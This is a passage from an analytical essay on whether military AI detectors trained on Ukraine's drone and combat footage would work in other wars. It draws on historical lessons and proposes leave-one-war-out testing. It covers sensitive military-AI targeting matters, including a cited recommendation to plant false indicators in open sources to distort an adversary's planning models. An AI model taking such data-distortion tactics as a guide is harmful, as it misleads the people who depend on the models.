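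Much of the saying's support also comes from how people choose examples. They start with disasters and look for the old lesson behind each one. Suppose 80 of 100 armies prepare for the last war and 20 do not, and a quarter of each group suffers a disaster. Of the 25 armies that suffer disasters, 20 had prepared for the last war. A historian who studied only the disasters might blame the old lesson, although it had made no difference to the risk. To find out whether preparing for the last war raises the risk, one also has to count the armies that did so and did well.

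Armies that seem to have learned the wrong lesson from the last war are always easy to find, because most wars have a loser, and the loser's plans look outdated in hindsight. Similar habits on the winning side attract little comment. Germany in 1940, for example, is usually cited as a case of innovation, although its officers had spent twenty years working on the lessons of 1918.

Lessons that carried over are also easy to forget, because they cause no scandal. The British army sped up its purchases of the two-pounder anti-tank gun because of evidence from Spain, according to Rehman. German fighter pilots replaced their rigid groups of three with looser pairs. Doctors in Spain developed ways of transfusing blood and sealing broken limbs in plaster that were useful in any later war, because the human body had not changed. The RAF used reports from Spain in its debates about protecting pilots.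 By October 1939 it had fitted armour to all its Hurricane fighters and half its Spitfires, Armstrong writes. These aircraft defended Britain the following summer. An air force can therefore learn one lesson well and another badly from the same war, even from the same set of reports.

Many of the successful lessons were narrow, such as how thick a plate must be to stop a bullet, while the unsuccessful ones tended to be about how a whole war would go. This may be because broad lessons depend on more conditions staying the same, including the enemy's plans. It may also be because a pilot can test a piece of armour on the ground the next morning, while nobody could test a theory of tank warfare against a real opponent until 1939. The cases here are too few to tell these explanations apart, and they include exceptions such as the German doctrine of the 1920s, which was broad but lasted well.

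Hindsight also makes it harder to judge what an army should have learned. Nordlund (2013) warns that historians of the Russo-Japanese War risk treating it as only a prelude to 1914, with a list of "lessons not learned". A reader today knows which reports to trust, but in 1905 the officer who recommended spreading the infantry out and the one who recommended courage both had evidence, and the Japanese had won. Kiesling distinguishes what an army could have known from what it knew. Prételat's 1938 exercise stands out now because the Germans later did almost the same thing. At the time it showed one possibility among several, and Kiesling points out that even the German high command was not yet ready to act on the idea.

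Some criticisms do not rely on hindsight, because they are based on what officers knew or could easily have checked at the time. The British could have tried out well-supported tanks in exercises, and people said so then. The deputy chiefs of staff had a written case for a ground-support aircraft in July 1939. These criticisms would hold even if the next war had gone differently.

A fair test of the saying would judge armies' plans before considering the outcomes. Historians could list armies that entered wars over some long period, including the winners, and collect what each had written about the coming war. Readers who did not know the results would judge how closely each plan followed the previous war, and only then would the plans be compared with what happened. Military historians would probably recognize a case as famous as 1940, but less famous wars could be used. None of the studies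 described here attempts this, so while they can help explain how particular armies went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often armies do.

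## Do armies and models fail for the same reasons?

Armies and models both use records of past wars to assess what they encounter in the next one. Historians and political scientists have studied the errors people make in doing this, and some closely resemble those of a detector trained on a single war. The history of armies can help predict how models will fail if these errors also have the same causes, but it can mislead if only the results are similar.

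### How leaders choose a precedent

In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May concluded that foreign policymakers "ordinarily use history badly", mostly by drawing simple comparisons with recent events. Francis Gavin retells one of May's cases in History News Network's *History and Military Policy*. In June 1950, US policy was to avoid using American forces in Korea. When North Korea invaded the South, President Truman and his advisers compared the situation with the 1930s, dropped the policy and went to war over territory that had seemed outside their area of interest months earlier.

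David Petraeus, who later commanded US forces in Iraq, reviewed research on how leaders use history in *Lessons of History and Lessons of Vietnam* (1986). Leaders give too much weight to dramatic events they lived through, especially the last war. They tend to take the first comparison that comes to mind without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. Once they believe an event is repeating itself, they mainly notice facts that support that belief. Petraeus drew partly on *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), in which the political scientist Robert Jervis applied psychology to leaders' decisions.

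The comparison with machine learning holds only if precedents actually shape decisions. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out that politicians also cite lessons to sell policies they already want for other reasons. In that case the precedent has no influence on the decision, whereas training data determine what a model does. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use precedents to think as well as to justify, and applies this to the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Officials could compare Vietnam with Korea, with the 1938 Munich agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, or with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. Korea and Munich seemed to favour fighting and Dien Bien Phu was a warning against it, so it mattered a great deal which one an official thought Vietnam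 resembled.

### Errors that armies and models share

Most leaders have few wars to learn from. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001), people base their view of how international politics works on "a very small historical sample": their formative experience as adults and the latest event that seems roughly similar. An officer may have thousands of vivid memories of one war, and an archive may hold millions of frames from one war, but each reflects only that war's conditions.

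With so few wars to learn from, it is easy to credit success to the wrong cause. Jervis warns against assuming that whatever came before an event caused it, according to The Cove's *Book Review* of the 2017 edition of his book. Leaders who have succeeded once are also likely to reuse the winning policy where it does not fit, which Jervis sums up as "nothing fails like success". Officers who put Japan's victories in Manchuria down to morale credited the wrong cause, and a detector that identifies vehicles by their background makes a similar mistake.

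Armies and models can both mistake coincidences for patterns when they learn from only a few wars. Suppose a historian compares the results of five wars with 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the attacker had more cavalry, and none of the conditions affected who won. If each condition is as random as a coin toss, it has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the results perfectly or being their exact opposite. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 72%, but it falls to about 4% with ten wars. A developer who has footage from five wars and looks for cues that point the same way in all of them faces the same odds, and more frames from those wars would not improve them.

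Armies and models also both learn from incomplete records. Adam Yang, a US Marine officer, gives examples in a review of Brent Sterling's *Other People's Wars*, a history of how American observers studied foreign conflicts. In 1855 the US Army sent three officers to watch the Crimean War, but commanders on both sides kept them waiting in neutral areas. In 1904 Japan kept American naval officers away from the waters off Port Arthur, so they relied on Japanese liaison officers and on foreign attachés who had seen the fighting. An archive made up mostly of strike footage is similarly incomplete. Sending more observers did not always help, because their reports often contradicted one another and important findings got lost among minor ones.

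Finally, both armies and models can fail when the opponent changes. Jervis found that leaders underestimate the factors they do not control, so they expect the next situation to look like the last. In 1973, Israeli tank crews met infantry armed with guided missiles. A detector may similarly have to recognize tanks covered by cages. The tank crews knew within hours that something was wrong, because they were losing tanks. But a detector gives no sign that it has missed a vehicle, so its users may not find out until the vehicle shoots at them.

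### Reasoning about a war nobody has seen

Officers can work out what might happen under conditions that no one has yet recorded. The Allied landings at Gallipoli in 1915 failed, and Jervis argues that the British concluded too broadly that landings from the sea were unlikely to succeed. The Americans, who had not taken part, asked why the landings had failed and whether those reasons would still apply. They saw that new technology and doctrine might solve the problems, and developed the tactics they later used against Japan.

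A detector trained on footage of tanks along tree lines does not learn why they stood there, so it cannot predict that they will stand somewhere else in a war with fewer drones. Its developers can predict this, and they can collect different pictures or remove the backgrounds in advance. A fair comparison therefore sets an army against both the model and the people who build and use it.

Theory can also lead people to ignore evidence. Yang writes that in the 1930s the US Army Air Corps took little notice of how German aircraft supported ground troops because it was interested mainly in strategic bombing. The Corps used its theory to decide which observations mattered, and these seemed unimportant.

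Large pretrained models weaken this contrast. A language model trained on much of the public web has presumably processed accounts of hundreds of wars, including arguments over why Gallipoli failed, and it can apply them to a case nobody has written about. Its sample is far larger than that of a general who remembers two wars. But the sample is limited to what people chose to write down, and its size does not guarantee that the model can recognize an unfamiliar howitzer.

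### A war does not come with a label

The lesson people draw from a war can change over the decades, while a T-72 tank in a picture is still a T-72 fifty years later. May, writing as the United States left Vietnam, thought the surprising mistake in Korea was the decision to fight at all. Gavin contrasts this with a 2021 article by Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, who argue that deterrence failed in 1950 because the United States had cut its troops in Korea to a token force.

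One war can also support two lessons that conflict. After Vietnam, Petraeus writes, American officers wanted clear goals and public support before any intervention, but also wanted to intervene early and with overwhelming force. Waiting for clear goals and public support makes it harder to intervene early. US Army observers of the 1973 war made separate recommendations to put more resources into combat units and to put more into supply, and the army spent several years trying to do both.

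Comparisons with armies are therefore weakest for models that recognize objects. They fit decision-support models better, because a developer who labels past plans as good or bad makes the same kind of judgement that historians still argue about.

### Who gains from the lesson?

Military services often prefer lessons that support what they already want. After the Crimean War, US Secretary of War Jefferson Davis and some army leaders argued that masonry forts had allowed Russia to repel the allied assaults, and used this to justify building more at home. They paid less attention to the attackers' poor coordination. The US Navy took the Russo-Japanese War as proof of Alfred Mahan's view that concentrated battleships win fleet actions. Yang allows that the Navy may have been right, but it had reason to like that conclusion before it had any evidence.

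A model has no service or budget to defend, so training it on data in which a shortcut fails will usually make it rely less on that shortcut. The British air staff, by contrast, kept to their plans despite the contrary evidence in reports from Spain.

The people who supply and select the data do have interests, however. A brigade may prefer to upload its successful strikes, and a company may prefer to test its detector on clear footage. These choices can distort the model even if nobody lies, and the distortion will not show up in the model's score if the same people choose the test pictures.

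Institutional self-interest does not explain every failure. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Lifting the Fog of Peace* (2017) finds Janine Davidson convincing when she rejects the idea that a single military culture, interested only in conventional war, kept the US armed forces from learning from small wars. Davidson shows that outside factors were often as much to blame. Similarly, a dataset may lack footage of snow because a brigade hid its failures, or because its drones could not fly in the cold.

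### Quick corrections and copied errors

The US Army took nine years after the 1973 war to settle on a doctrine that it kept. A developer can often retrain a detector in days once labelled pictures exist. Collecting and labelling the pictures takes longer, as it did for Project Maven in Ukraine, but the whole process is still much faster than changing doctrine.

Models are also much easier to test. A developer can show a detector the same truck against a thousand backgrounds and see when its answer changes. Historians can't rerun the battle of Mukden to see what would have happened if the Russian generals had refused to retreat. Armies use exercises instead, but people design them to suit themselves. The National Interest's *How America's Generals Can Learn from Their Errors* quotes a 1971 review of US Army education that found its war games "generally euphoric", with the army always winning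 easily.

The disadvantage of a model is that every unit may run the same copy. Suppose 100 units each have to judge an unfamiliar vehicle, and a typical officer would be wrong 10% of the time. If the officers' errors are independent, about 10 units will be wrong, and the chance of 25 or more being wrong at once is less than 1 in 50,000. A shared model that misjudges one in ten types of vehicle makes the same number of errors on average, but when the vehicle is one of those types, all 100 units are wrong together. An enemy who discovers such a type can use it everywhere, but a single correction also reaches every unit.

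Officers read the same manuals, so their errors are not really independent. A lesson can also spread well beyond one army. Levy (1994) notes in *Learning and foreign policy* that leaders invoked Munich over Korea, over Suez in 1956 and in the Cuban missile crisis. Still, an army usually has some dissenting officers, like those who reported from Manchuria that infantry should spread out. Identical copies of a model never disagree, so an army that uses only one model has to get dissent from people or add a different model.

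### Political filtering and Chinese military AI

China's military may be training models on records that it has itself distorted. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and it uses simulations and AI planning tools partly to make up for this. In 2025, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* argued that Chinese intelligence officers are afraid to contradict what their leaders believe. Planning tools trained on their reports may therefore rely on "sanitized or incomplete" information and overestimate China's chances in a war over Taiwan. The article does not measure any Chinese system. It also recommends that the United States plant false indicators in open sources, which would add an enemy's distortions to the Chinese military's own.

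Such an error would be hard to find. Suppose 60 of 100 brigades are ready for war, and half of the other 40 falsely report that they are. A model trained on the reports learns that 80 are ready. If developers test it on held-out reports of the same kind, a model that reproduces every report, including the false ones, scores 100%, while a model that is right about every brigade scores 80%.

Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that false reporting directly affects decision-support tools that use readiness, logistics or personnel reports. Targeting and undersea tracking are much less exposed because they are trained mainly on sensor data. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a procurement study from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that China is seeking AI for both sensing and decision support. Lim's distinction seems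 right for false reports, though sensor footage still depends on where people point the cameras.

Lim searched about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control in the Chinese military's official newspaper. About 340 linked AI to training data or data quality, and one warned that skewed data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. The newspaper also discussed fabricated data, but no article connected the fear created by recent purges of senior officers to the data that military AI would learn from. Lim acknowledges that officers may see the connection but be unable to print it. The best evidence that false reports exist is a set of disciplinary rules from late 2025, in which the military leadership warned against "fabricated training results". Lim only infers that those results reach any model's training data.

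*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of a related effect in civilian models, showing that government control of the media influences what models write by way of their training data. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Such a gap could have other causes, but *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the government. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, and Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete memorized phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. These results show that political control of a source can affect a model's output, but they concern opinions about a government,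 which are very different from estimates of whether a brigade can fight.

### From a comparison to a test

Comparing models with armies is most useful for choosing what to test. Japan's attacks in Manchuria worked partly because Russian commanders were quick to retreat, so a buyer might ask whether a detector's high score also depends on something the enemy did, such as leaving vehicles in the open. Given the false readiness reports, the buyer might also check some of a model's labels against a source the reporting units do not control.

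The comparison with armies cannot show that a particular model will fail. Even armies sometimes learn the right lessons. Williamson Murray's survey of their attempts over the past two centuries found a "decidedly mixed record", according to the *Introduction for Learning the Lessons of Modern War*. A model that detects tank hulls may still work in the next war, as the methods of the doctors in Spain worked everywhere, rather than fail as the French high command did in 1940.

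Petraeus quotes Mark Twain's warning that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. An army would overgeneralize in the same way if it read about Maven's first weeks in Ukraine and refused every model trained abroad.

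## Which of Ukraine's data could serve in another war?

Armies can use some of Ukraine's data without using all of it. The archives hold pictures of drones, tanks, soldiers, trenches and vans, and some of these would look and mean the same in another war. The size of that share is disputed.

### How far does the archive reach?

Ruslan Prylypko, who heads work on command and control systems at Aerorozvidka, told CEPA that Ukraine has "essentially a universal military dataset". He argues that the data cover a wide range of targets, recorded in real operations and carefully tagged, so a developer can extract whatever a particular task needs. Any war between modern armies will involve vehicles, drones and infantry, and probably no other collection has so many of them filmed in combat. But the dataset is universal only in its variety of targets, not in its landscapes, enemies and civilians, which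 matter just as much when a model is used in another war.

Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, argue that the plentiful combat data held by the United States and Israel cannot replace Ukraine's, because they come largely from overhead surveillance and from operations against weaker opponents. Ukraine has recorded a conventional war full of drones, the kind of war that worries the Pentagon most, and people with combat experience label the footage. The United States also saves little of what its sensors collect. Its warships, for example, keep a minuscule share of the roughly 150 terabytes of raw data they produce each day. Steckler and Winter-Levy concede, however, that battlefield data lose value as wars change.

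Project Maven's trouble in Ukraine in 2022 supports them, since years of footage of insurgents had done little to prepare its models for Russian armour. Conversely, a model trained on trench warfare in the Donbas may be poorly prepared for insurgents in a city. Even if Ukraine's data are the best available for a war with China, they may not be good enough to rely on.

### Continuity in war, and the Pacific

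The political scientist Stephen Biddle gave a reason to expect more to carry over, though he was writing about warfare in general, not AI. In *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the war in Ukraine resembles earlier wars more than most commentators think. Tank losses were heavy, but they were also heavy in the world wars. Troops could still survive modern firepower by dispersing, digging in and using cover, and they suffered when they didn't, much as in 1918. If Biddle is right, soldiers in the next war will react to fire in familiar ways, and footage of how Russian units hide should help an army find other hidden units.

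Drones have become far more important since Biddle wrote. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that they now cause more casualties on both sides than any other weapon. Biddle could answer that armies have adapted to deadlier weapons for over a century. But even if tactics stayed the same, the images a detector has to process could differ from its training data. A company that takes cover in a tree line near Pokrovsk might use a multi-storey car park in Taipei, and a detector trained on tree lines might not recognize the same tactic there.

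Writers on the Pacific have had a similar argument about the lessons people should draw from Ukraine. Huminski, in *The risks of learning the wrong lessons in Ukraine*, warned in May 2023 that operational lessons from Ukraine are "not wholly applicable" to a war over Taiwan. Ukraine gets its supplies through NATO countries that Russia does not attack, whereas China would probably attack American bases and shipping. Small drones had done well against Russian tanks partly because Russia had failed to use its counter-drone equipment widely, and China might not make that mistake. But Steckler and Winter-Levy write that a large percentage of drone missions now fail because of jamming and other countermeasures, so footage from 2026 comes from a much more hostile environment than the one Huminski described.

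Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, is more optimistic in *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, a paper for the Australian Army. He argues that Ukraine's lessons could help in almost any conflict Australia might face, if planners first pass them through four "filters": geography and distance; terrain, vegetation and weather; politics and culture; and the capability of the likely enemy. For example, long-range strikes would matter even more in the Pacific, while the density of drones seen over eastern Ukraine could recur in the Taiwan Strait but not across the open ocean.

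Huminski and Ryan disagree less than this suggests, since both want armies to be selective and both expect China to fight differently from Russia. Ryan's approach depends on someone who knows which conditions have changed and can reason about the consequences. A planner who reads that forest covers 60% of Taiwan and nearly 17% of Ukraine can conclude that drones will see less of the ground in Taiwan. A detector doesn't adjust for the extra forest on its own, so its developers have to do it.

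### Seven kinds of data and three possible wars

The table rates how closely each kind of data from Ukraine would match a war in the Gulf, the Baltic or the Taiwan Strait. Each cell rates appearance, frequency and meaning, in that order. A low rating for appearance points to covariate shift, for frequency to label shift, and for meaning to concept shift. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how close the matches are.

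| Data from Ukraine | Gulf | Baltic | Taiwan Strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed drones | high / medium / medium | high / high / high | medium / unknown / low |
| Russian-made vehicles | high / low / low | high / high / medium | low / low / low |
| Infantry | medium / low / medium | high / medium / medium | medium / unknown / medium |
| Trenches | low / low / low | medium / medium / medium | low / low / medium |
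| Ships | low / low / low | medium / low / low | low / low / low |
| Electronic interference | low / unknown / medium | high / high / high | low / unknown / medium |
| Civilians and their vehicles | low / low / low | medium / low / low | low / low / low |

Data on Shahed drones are the best candidate for reuse. Iran designed the Shahed and Russia builds its own versions, so the drones flown at Kuwait and Kyiv have the same triangular wing. But the versions now differ in other ways. *Lessons from Ukraine for Defending Gulf Airspace from Shaheds* (Zhluktenko, 2026) lists Russian changes that include black paint for night attacks, jet engines, and decoys with a lens that enlarges their radar echo. Major Timur Khromaev, a Ukrainian officer who worked with the Emirati military, said drones in the Gulf were much simpler than Russia's, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainians in the Persian Gulf*.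 A model that recognizes the Russian versions should therefore recognize the Iranian ones at least as well, as long as its training data still include the older, plainer type.

The number of Shaheds is harder to compare. Khromaev counted 2,000 Iranian drones in the first four weeks, or about 71 a day, while Russia launched more than 200 a day from February to April 2026, according to The Insider. But Gulf News' *Tracing the US military's learning curve on fighting Iran's drones* quotes American officers saying that Iran launched over 2,000 within days, after which the number fell by 83%. Khromaev may have counted only drones aimed at the Emirates. Either way, when the rate falls so quickly, any single estimate of how many alarms are real goes out of date within a week or two.

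A Shahed's shape is also not enough to identify a drone as hostile. In December 2025 the US military stationed a squadron of LUCAS attack drones, which it modelled on the Shahed, in the Middle East. A detector that has learned to treat any triangular wing as hostile could send an interceptor after one of them. Taiwan has a delta-winged attack drone, the Chien Hsiang, and Chinese companies have exhibited Shahed-like designs, so shape alone would not identify a drone's owner over the Taiwan Strait. Ukraine's data would be safest to reuse in the Baltic, where a war would probably involve the drone types that Ukraine records every night. Fortune (2026) reports that Russian attack drones have already entered Polish and Romanian airspace.

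A model that recognizes Russian-made vehicles can still mistake a friendly one for an enemy. The Emirates and Kuwait both operate the BMP-3, an infantry fighting vehicle that Russia uses in Ukraine, so a detector trained on Ukraine's data might recognize one perfectly in the Gulf and mark its friendly crew as a target. Poland also still has vehicles of Soviet design, though far fewer since it gave many to Ukraine. An army can reduce this problem by having the model report only the type of vehicle and using other information to decide whose it is. The archive is of little use for training a model to recognize Chinese armour, most of which is different.

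People have the same shape everywhere, and some of their behaviour under attack should also carry over to another war. Ukraine's footage includes soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid a drone, according to UNITED24 Media. Thermal appearance carries over less reliably. A soldier looks bright against a snowy field, but desert ground in summer can be hotter than skin, so the same soldier may look dark or blend in. Telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones is still a major challenge even in Ukraine, according to Varenikova (2026), in the New York Times report *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. Footage from one more front would not solve this problem, since uniforms and markings differ between armies.

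Footage of trenches would be most useful in the Baltic states, which are building bunkers and anti-tank obstacles along their borders. But about half of Estonia and Latvia is forest, which would hide many of the kinds of positions that drones can film from directly above in the Donbas. In the first weeks of a war, a model would also have few trenches to find, and more drainage ditches and roadworks to mistake for them. Taiwan's defenders could use mountains and cities instead of trenches. The 2026 fighting in the Gulf states was against drones and missiles, so trenches hardly mattered.

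The widest gap in the data is at sea. Ukraine's defence ministry does not list ships among the targets in the Avengers frames. Ukraine has attacked many Russian ships in the Black Sea, and Russia's Baltic Fleet uses some of the same classes, but those attacks provide examples of only a few dozen ships, while a crowded strait has thousands of vessels. It would also be hard to judge which of those vessels were serving the military. Ryan expects armies in a Pacific war to carry supplies on civil vessels, so a ferry that is harmless one week might carry troops the next. In the Gulf, Khromaev noticed very active boat traffic, and a fast attack boat can look much like a fishing boat from the air.

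Training models to handle electronic interference requires different records: radio signals, lost video links and false satellite positions. Ukraine's records are valuable for the Baltic, where Russian jammers would produce similar signals. They would be less useful in a Pacific war, because Chinese jammers would produce different signals and Ryan expects both sides to attack each other's satellites, which Ukraine's data can barely represent. Khromaev adds that the Gulf's humidity, temperature swings and coastline affect jamming, radar and the drones themselves. Ukraine's video archive may understate interference even in Ukraine, because if jamming cuts a drone's video link and the drone crashes, footage of the worst minutes of the flight may never reach the archive.

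Ukraine's data on civilian life would be the least useful in another war. Russian troops in Ukraine have often attacked on motorcycles, so a motorcycle near the front is a strong sign of a soldier. That sign would be unreliable in Taiwan, which has about 14 million scooters and motorcycles for 23 million people. Civilians have also left much of the Ukrainian front line, whereas a war in the Baltic could begin with roads full of families driving away from the border, many of them in the same models of car that both armies use in Ukraine.

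A model that follows a target chosen by a person avoids part of this problem and leaves the rest to that person. In a test that Varenikova watched, a drone pilot marked a point near a dark green minivan, and the software shifted its aim onto the vehicle. It would do the same for any minivan in any country. The pilot must judge whether the people inside are soldiers, and a pilot trained in Ukraine may rely on assumptions from there.

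### Did Ukrainian-trained models work in the Gulf?

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 is the closest thing to a real test, because Ukrainians helped defend another region against the same family of drones. Ukraine sent more than 200 specialists. According to MCAC's *Zelenskyy says Ukrainian forces shot down Shahed drones in Middle Eastern countries*, President Zelenskyy said they had used Ukrainian-made interceptors to shoot down Shaheds in several Middle Eastern countries, in active operations and not just exercises.

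This is good evidence that Ukrainian crews and drones can work outside Ukraine, but it is almost no evidence about models. Varenikova reports that the interceptors Ukraine offered during the war had no AI systems. Zhluktenko, who analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes crews using radar to learn where to look, then steering by hand towards a target on a video screen. An instructor quoted by DW says it takes about five months to train such a pilot, though Zhluktenko cites a Ukrainian school that needs four weeks to reach a success rate of roughly 50%. The crews had to recognise targets themselves, and people adjust to a new coastline without retraining on labelled frames.

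The software in the P1-Sun Long, an interceptor from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, was trained on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* reports that SkyFall also used simulations and a device that imitates a Shahed's heat. In the test that Varenikova describes, the software spotted a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer, told the software to follow the target, and pressed a button for the final attack. SkyFall counts dozens of AI-assisted hits since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall.

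Those hits were against Russian drones. The Emirates obtained exclusive rights in the Gulf to SkyFall's interceptors, but a critical shortage of operators and incomplete integration delayed the first deliveries, according to Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026). There seems to be no public record of whether those drones carry the AI system, or of its software recognizing a Shahed over the Gulf.

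The other candidate is Merops, an American system whose interceptor drone has destroyed more than 1,000 Shaheds in Ukraine, according to NV's *Ukraine-tested U.S. drone downs Iranian Shahed over Kuwait*. It uses AI to navigate when an enemy jams its communications, Newsday reports. Navigation is a different task from recognition, so even an excellent record for Merops would be only partial evidence about a target-recognition model. Quwa, a defence news site, says that Merops draws on "Ukrainian battlefield data". That could mean training a model on footage or improving the aircraft based on its performance in combat.

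There is little evidence of how well the interceptor drones have worked in the Gulf. The US Army bought 13,000 of them within about eight days of the start of the war. In April the army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, praised them to Congress but did not say how often crews had used them or how many Shaheds they had shot down (Altman, 2026, *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*). That month, one went out of control during a test at an American base in Saudi Arabia and crashed into a toilet block (The Citizen, *US turns to Ukrainian counter-drone tech after Iran attacks*).

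In July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, American forces in Kuwait used Merops to destroy at least one Shahed. Алєксєєв, citing Business Insider, describes this as the first time American forces had used the system in combat. If so, Driscoll was praising a quick purchase and results in Ukraine when he spoke in April, and the headline about protected troops overstated the evidence.

One success does not give a success rate unless the number of failed attempts is also known. Ukraine's top general has said that his country flew about 6,300 interceptor missions in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones of various types, or roughly one for every four missions. Neither the United States nor any Gulf state has published figures for both missions and drones destroyed. That does not show that the models failed, since armies have reasons to keep both good and bad results secret.

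The equipment around the interceptors did need changes. The US military added radars to Merops for the Middle East, and these were particularly helpful when several projectiles were in the air at once, according to an official cited in Rozouvan's *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations*. Zhluktenko points out that Gulf states have much of their infrastructure along a narrow coast, so defenders get fewer chances to intercept a drone than in a country as large as Ukraine. A recognition model that takes several seconds to reach a confident identification could be as accurate in the Gulf as in Ukraine and still be too slow there.

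The Gulf climate might suit interceptors but hinder their cameras. Zhluktenko considers the warm weather there better for interceptors than a Ukrainian winter. But the machine vision on many of them relies on a thermal camera, according to Forces News, and humid air absorbs some of the heat radiation the camera detects. A Shahed's engine would also stand out less against warm, moist air than against a cold, clear sky. How much this would reduce accuracy is unknown, and the effect may be small at close range.

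If the loss were large, developers might be able to repair it quickly. Ukraine favours small models that run on cheap chips and that developers can retrain as conditions change, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. SkyFall says it can update its model remotely, wherever the crew is. Developers would need labelled video from the Gulf. The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* reports that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar have since signed ten-year drone agreements with Ukraine. If the partners share recordings of Iranian attacks, developers will have footage from a second environment of the Shahed, the target that Ukraine's archive already covers best.

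## How can the risk be tested and reduced?

Shared recordings from the Gulf would let developers train a drone detector on one war and test it on another. They can't do this within Ukraine's platforms, because all the data there come from the same war. The most direct check is a leave-one-war-out test, in which developers train a model on every war they have data for except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each war.

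### Running a leave-one-war-out test

Testers first have to decide what counts as a separate war, because data from different countries can come from the same one. Public damage labels exist for Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Gaza, but the same American-led coalition bombed Mosul in Iraq and Raqqa in Syria within about a year, against the same enemy. Training on Mosul and testing on Raqqa would test a model on a new city but in much the same war, so a tester who leaves one of these cities out of the training data should leave out the other too.

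The data from all the wars then needs the same labels. Annotators for one war may have a class for pickups with a machine gun on the back, while annotators for another file them under "other vehicle". Merging classes until they match is quick, but if "military truck" and "civilian truck" both become "truck", the test can no longer detect the most dangerous mistake, which is labeling a civilian truck as military. A better method is for one team to relabel a sample from each war by the same written rules and measure how often two annotators agree. If they disagree about one truck in ten, a gap of a few points between the model's scores on two wars could come from the labeling alone.

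The army sets a limit for each kind of error before anyone sees a score. Brown and colleagues suggest that evaluators could accept lower accuracy on data that differ greatly from the training data. That is reasonable when the model misses a howitzer, but hard to defend when it marks an ambulance as a target, because ambulances are just as protected in an unfamiliar war.

Developers must also use only the training wars to make every choice, including when to stop training and how confident the model must be to raise an alarm. If they set the alarm threshold with labels from the war they left out, the score will be too high, since an army entering a new war won't have those labels.

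Finally, testers report the scores for each war separately. Suppose the limits are to find at least 80% of military vehicles and to flag at most 5% of civilian ones:

| War left out | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 3% | Yes |
| B | 90% | 4% | Yes |
| C | 91% | 2% | Yes |
| D | 62% | 7% | No |
| Average | 84% | 4% | Yes |

The model passes on its average score across wars but fails in war D. To find out whether war D was unfamiliar or just hard, the testers can train a second model on part of that war's data and test it on the rest. They should also check calibration in each war.

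The deployed model will usually be a new one trained on all four wars, so the test evaluates the training method, not that particular model. Models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently in new conditions, so testers should train several in each round and report the worst result as well as the average.

### What can two or three wars show?

Suppose a way of training produces models that fail in a share f of all wars. The chance that it passes in k wars picked at random is

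(1 − f)^k

If the method passes in all three of three wars, its failure rate f could still be as high as 63%, because a method with that failure rate would pass all three about 5% of the time. After two passes out of two, f could be as high as 78%. To rule out a failure rate above 10% with the same confidence, the method would have to pass in all 29 of 29 wars. These figures are optimistic, because the wars with plenty of footage are not a random sample and the rounds of the test share much of their training data.

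A failure is more informative than a success. If a detector trained on data from Ukraine fails in the Gulf, that one failure proves that good results in Ukraine do not guarantee good results elsewhere. With only two wars, each round of testing uses a model trained on a single war, which may have learned shortcuts that one environment does not expose. The failure is therefore little guide to how a model trained on both wars would perform in a third. But it does apply to models trained only on data from Ukraine, the kind armies are about to use.

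Testers can also hold out part of one war's data from training, such as a winter, a sector of the front or the footage from one brigade's cameras, and test the model on it. This is easier than handling a new war, so a model that fails isn't ready for one. Brown and colleagues recommend a similar check during development, holding out whole categories of data instead of random samples.

### Testing without sharing the footage

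A leave-one-war-out test needs data from several wars, and the owners may refuse to pool it. Ukraine lets its partners train models inside Avengers Labs but not download the frames. Another army may be just as unwilling to upload its footage to a Ukrainian platform.

Brown and colleagues describe two ways to test a model when the evaluator wants to keep the test data secret. The evaluator can send the developer unlabelled pictures and score the model's answers. This keeps the labels secret but reveals the pictures, which may be more sensitive. Alternatively, the developer can give the model to the evaluator, who runs it and returns only the scores. Because Avengers partners may use their finished models in their own defence projects, Denmark could run a Ukrainian-trained detector on Danish footage without Ukraine releasing any of its own footage. Ukraine could likewise run a foreign detector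 on Ukrainian footage.

This works for testing a finished model, but training on several wars is harder. Either one side uploads its data, or the model has to move between platforms and train a little on each. Moving the model is risky too, because people can sometimes recover information about the training data from it.

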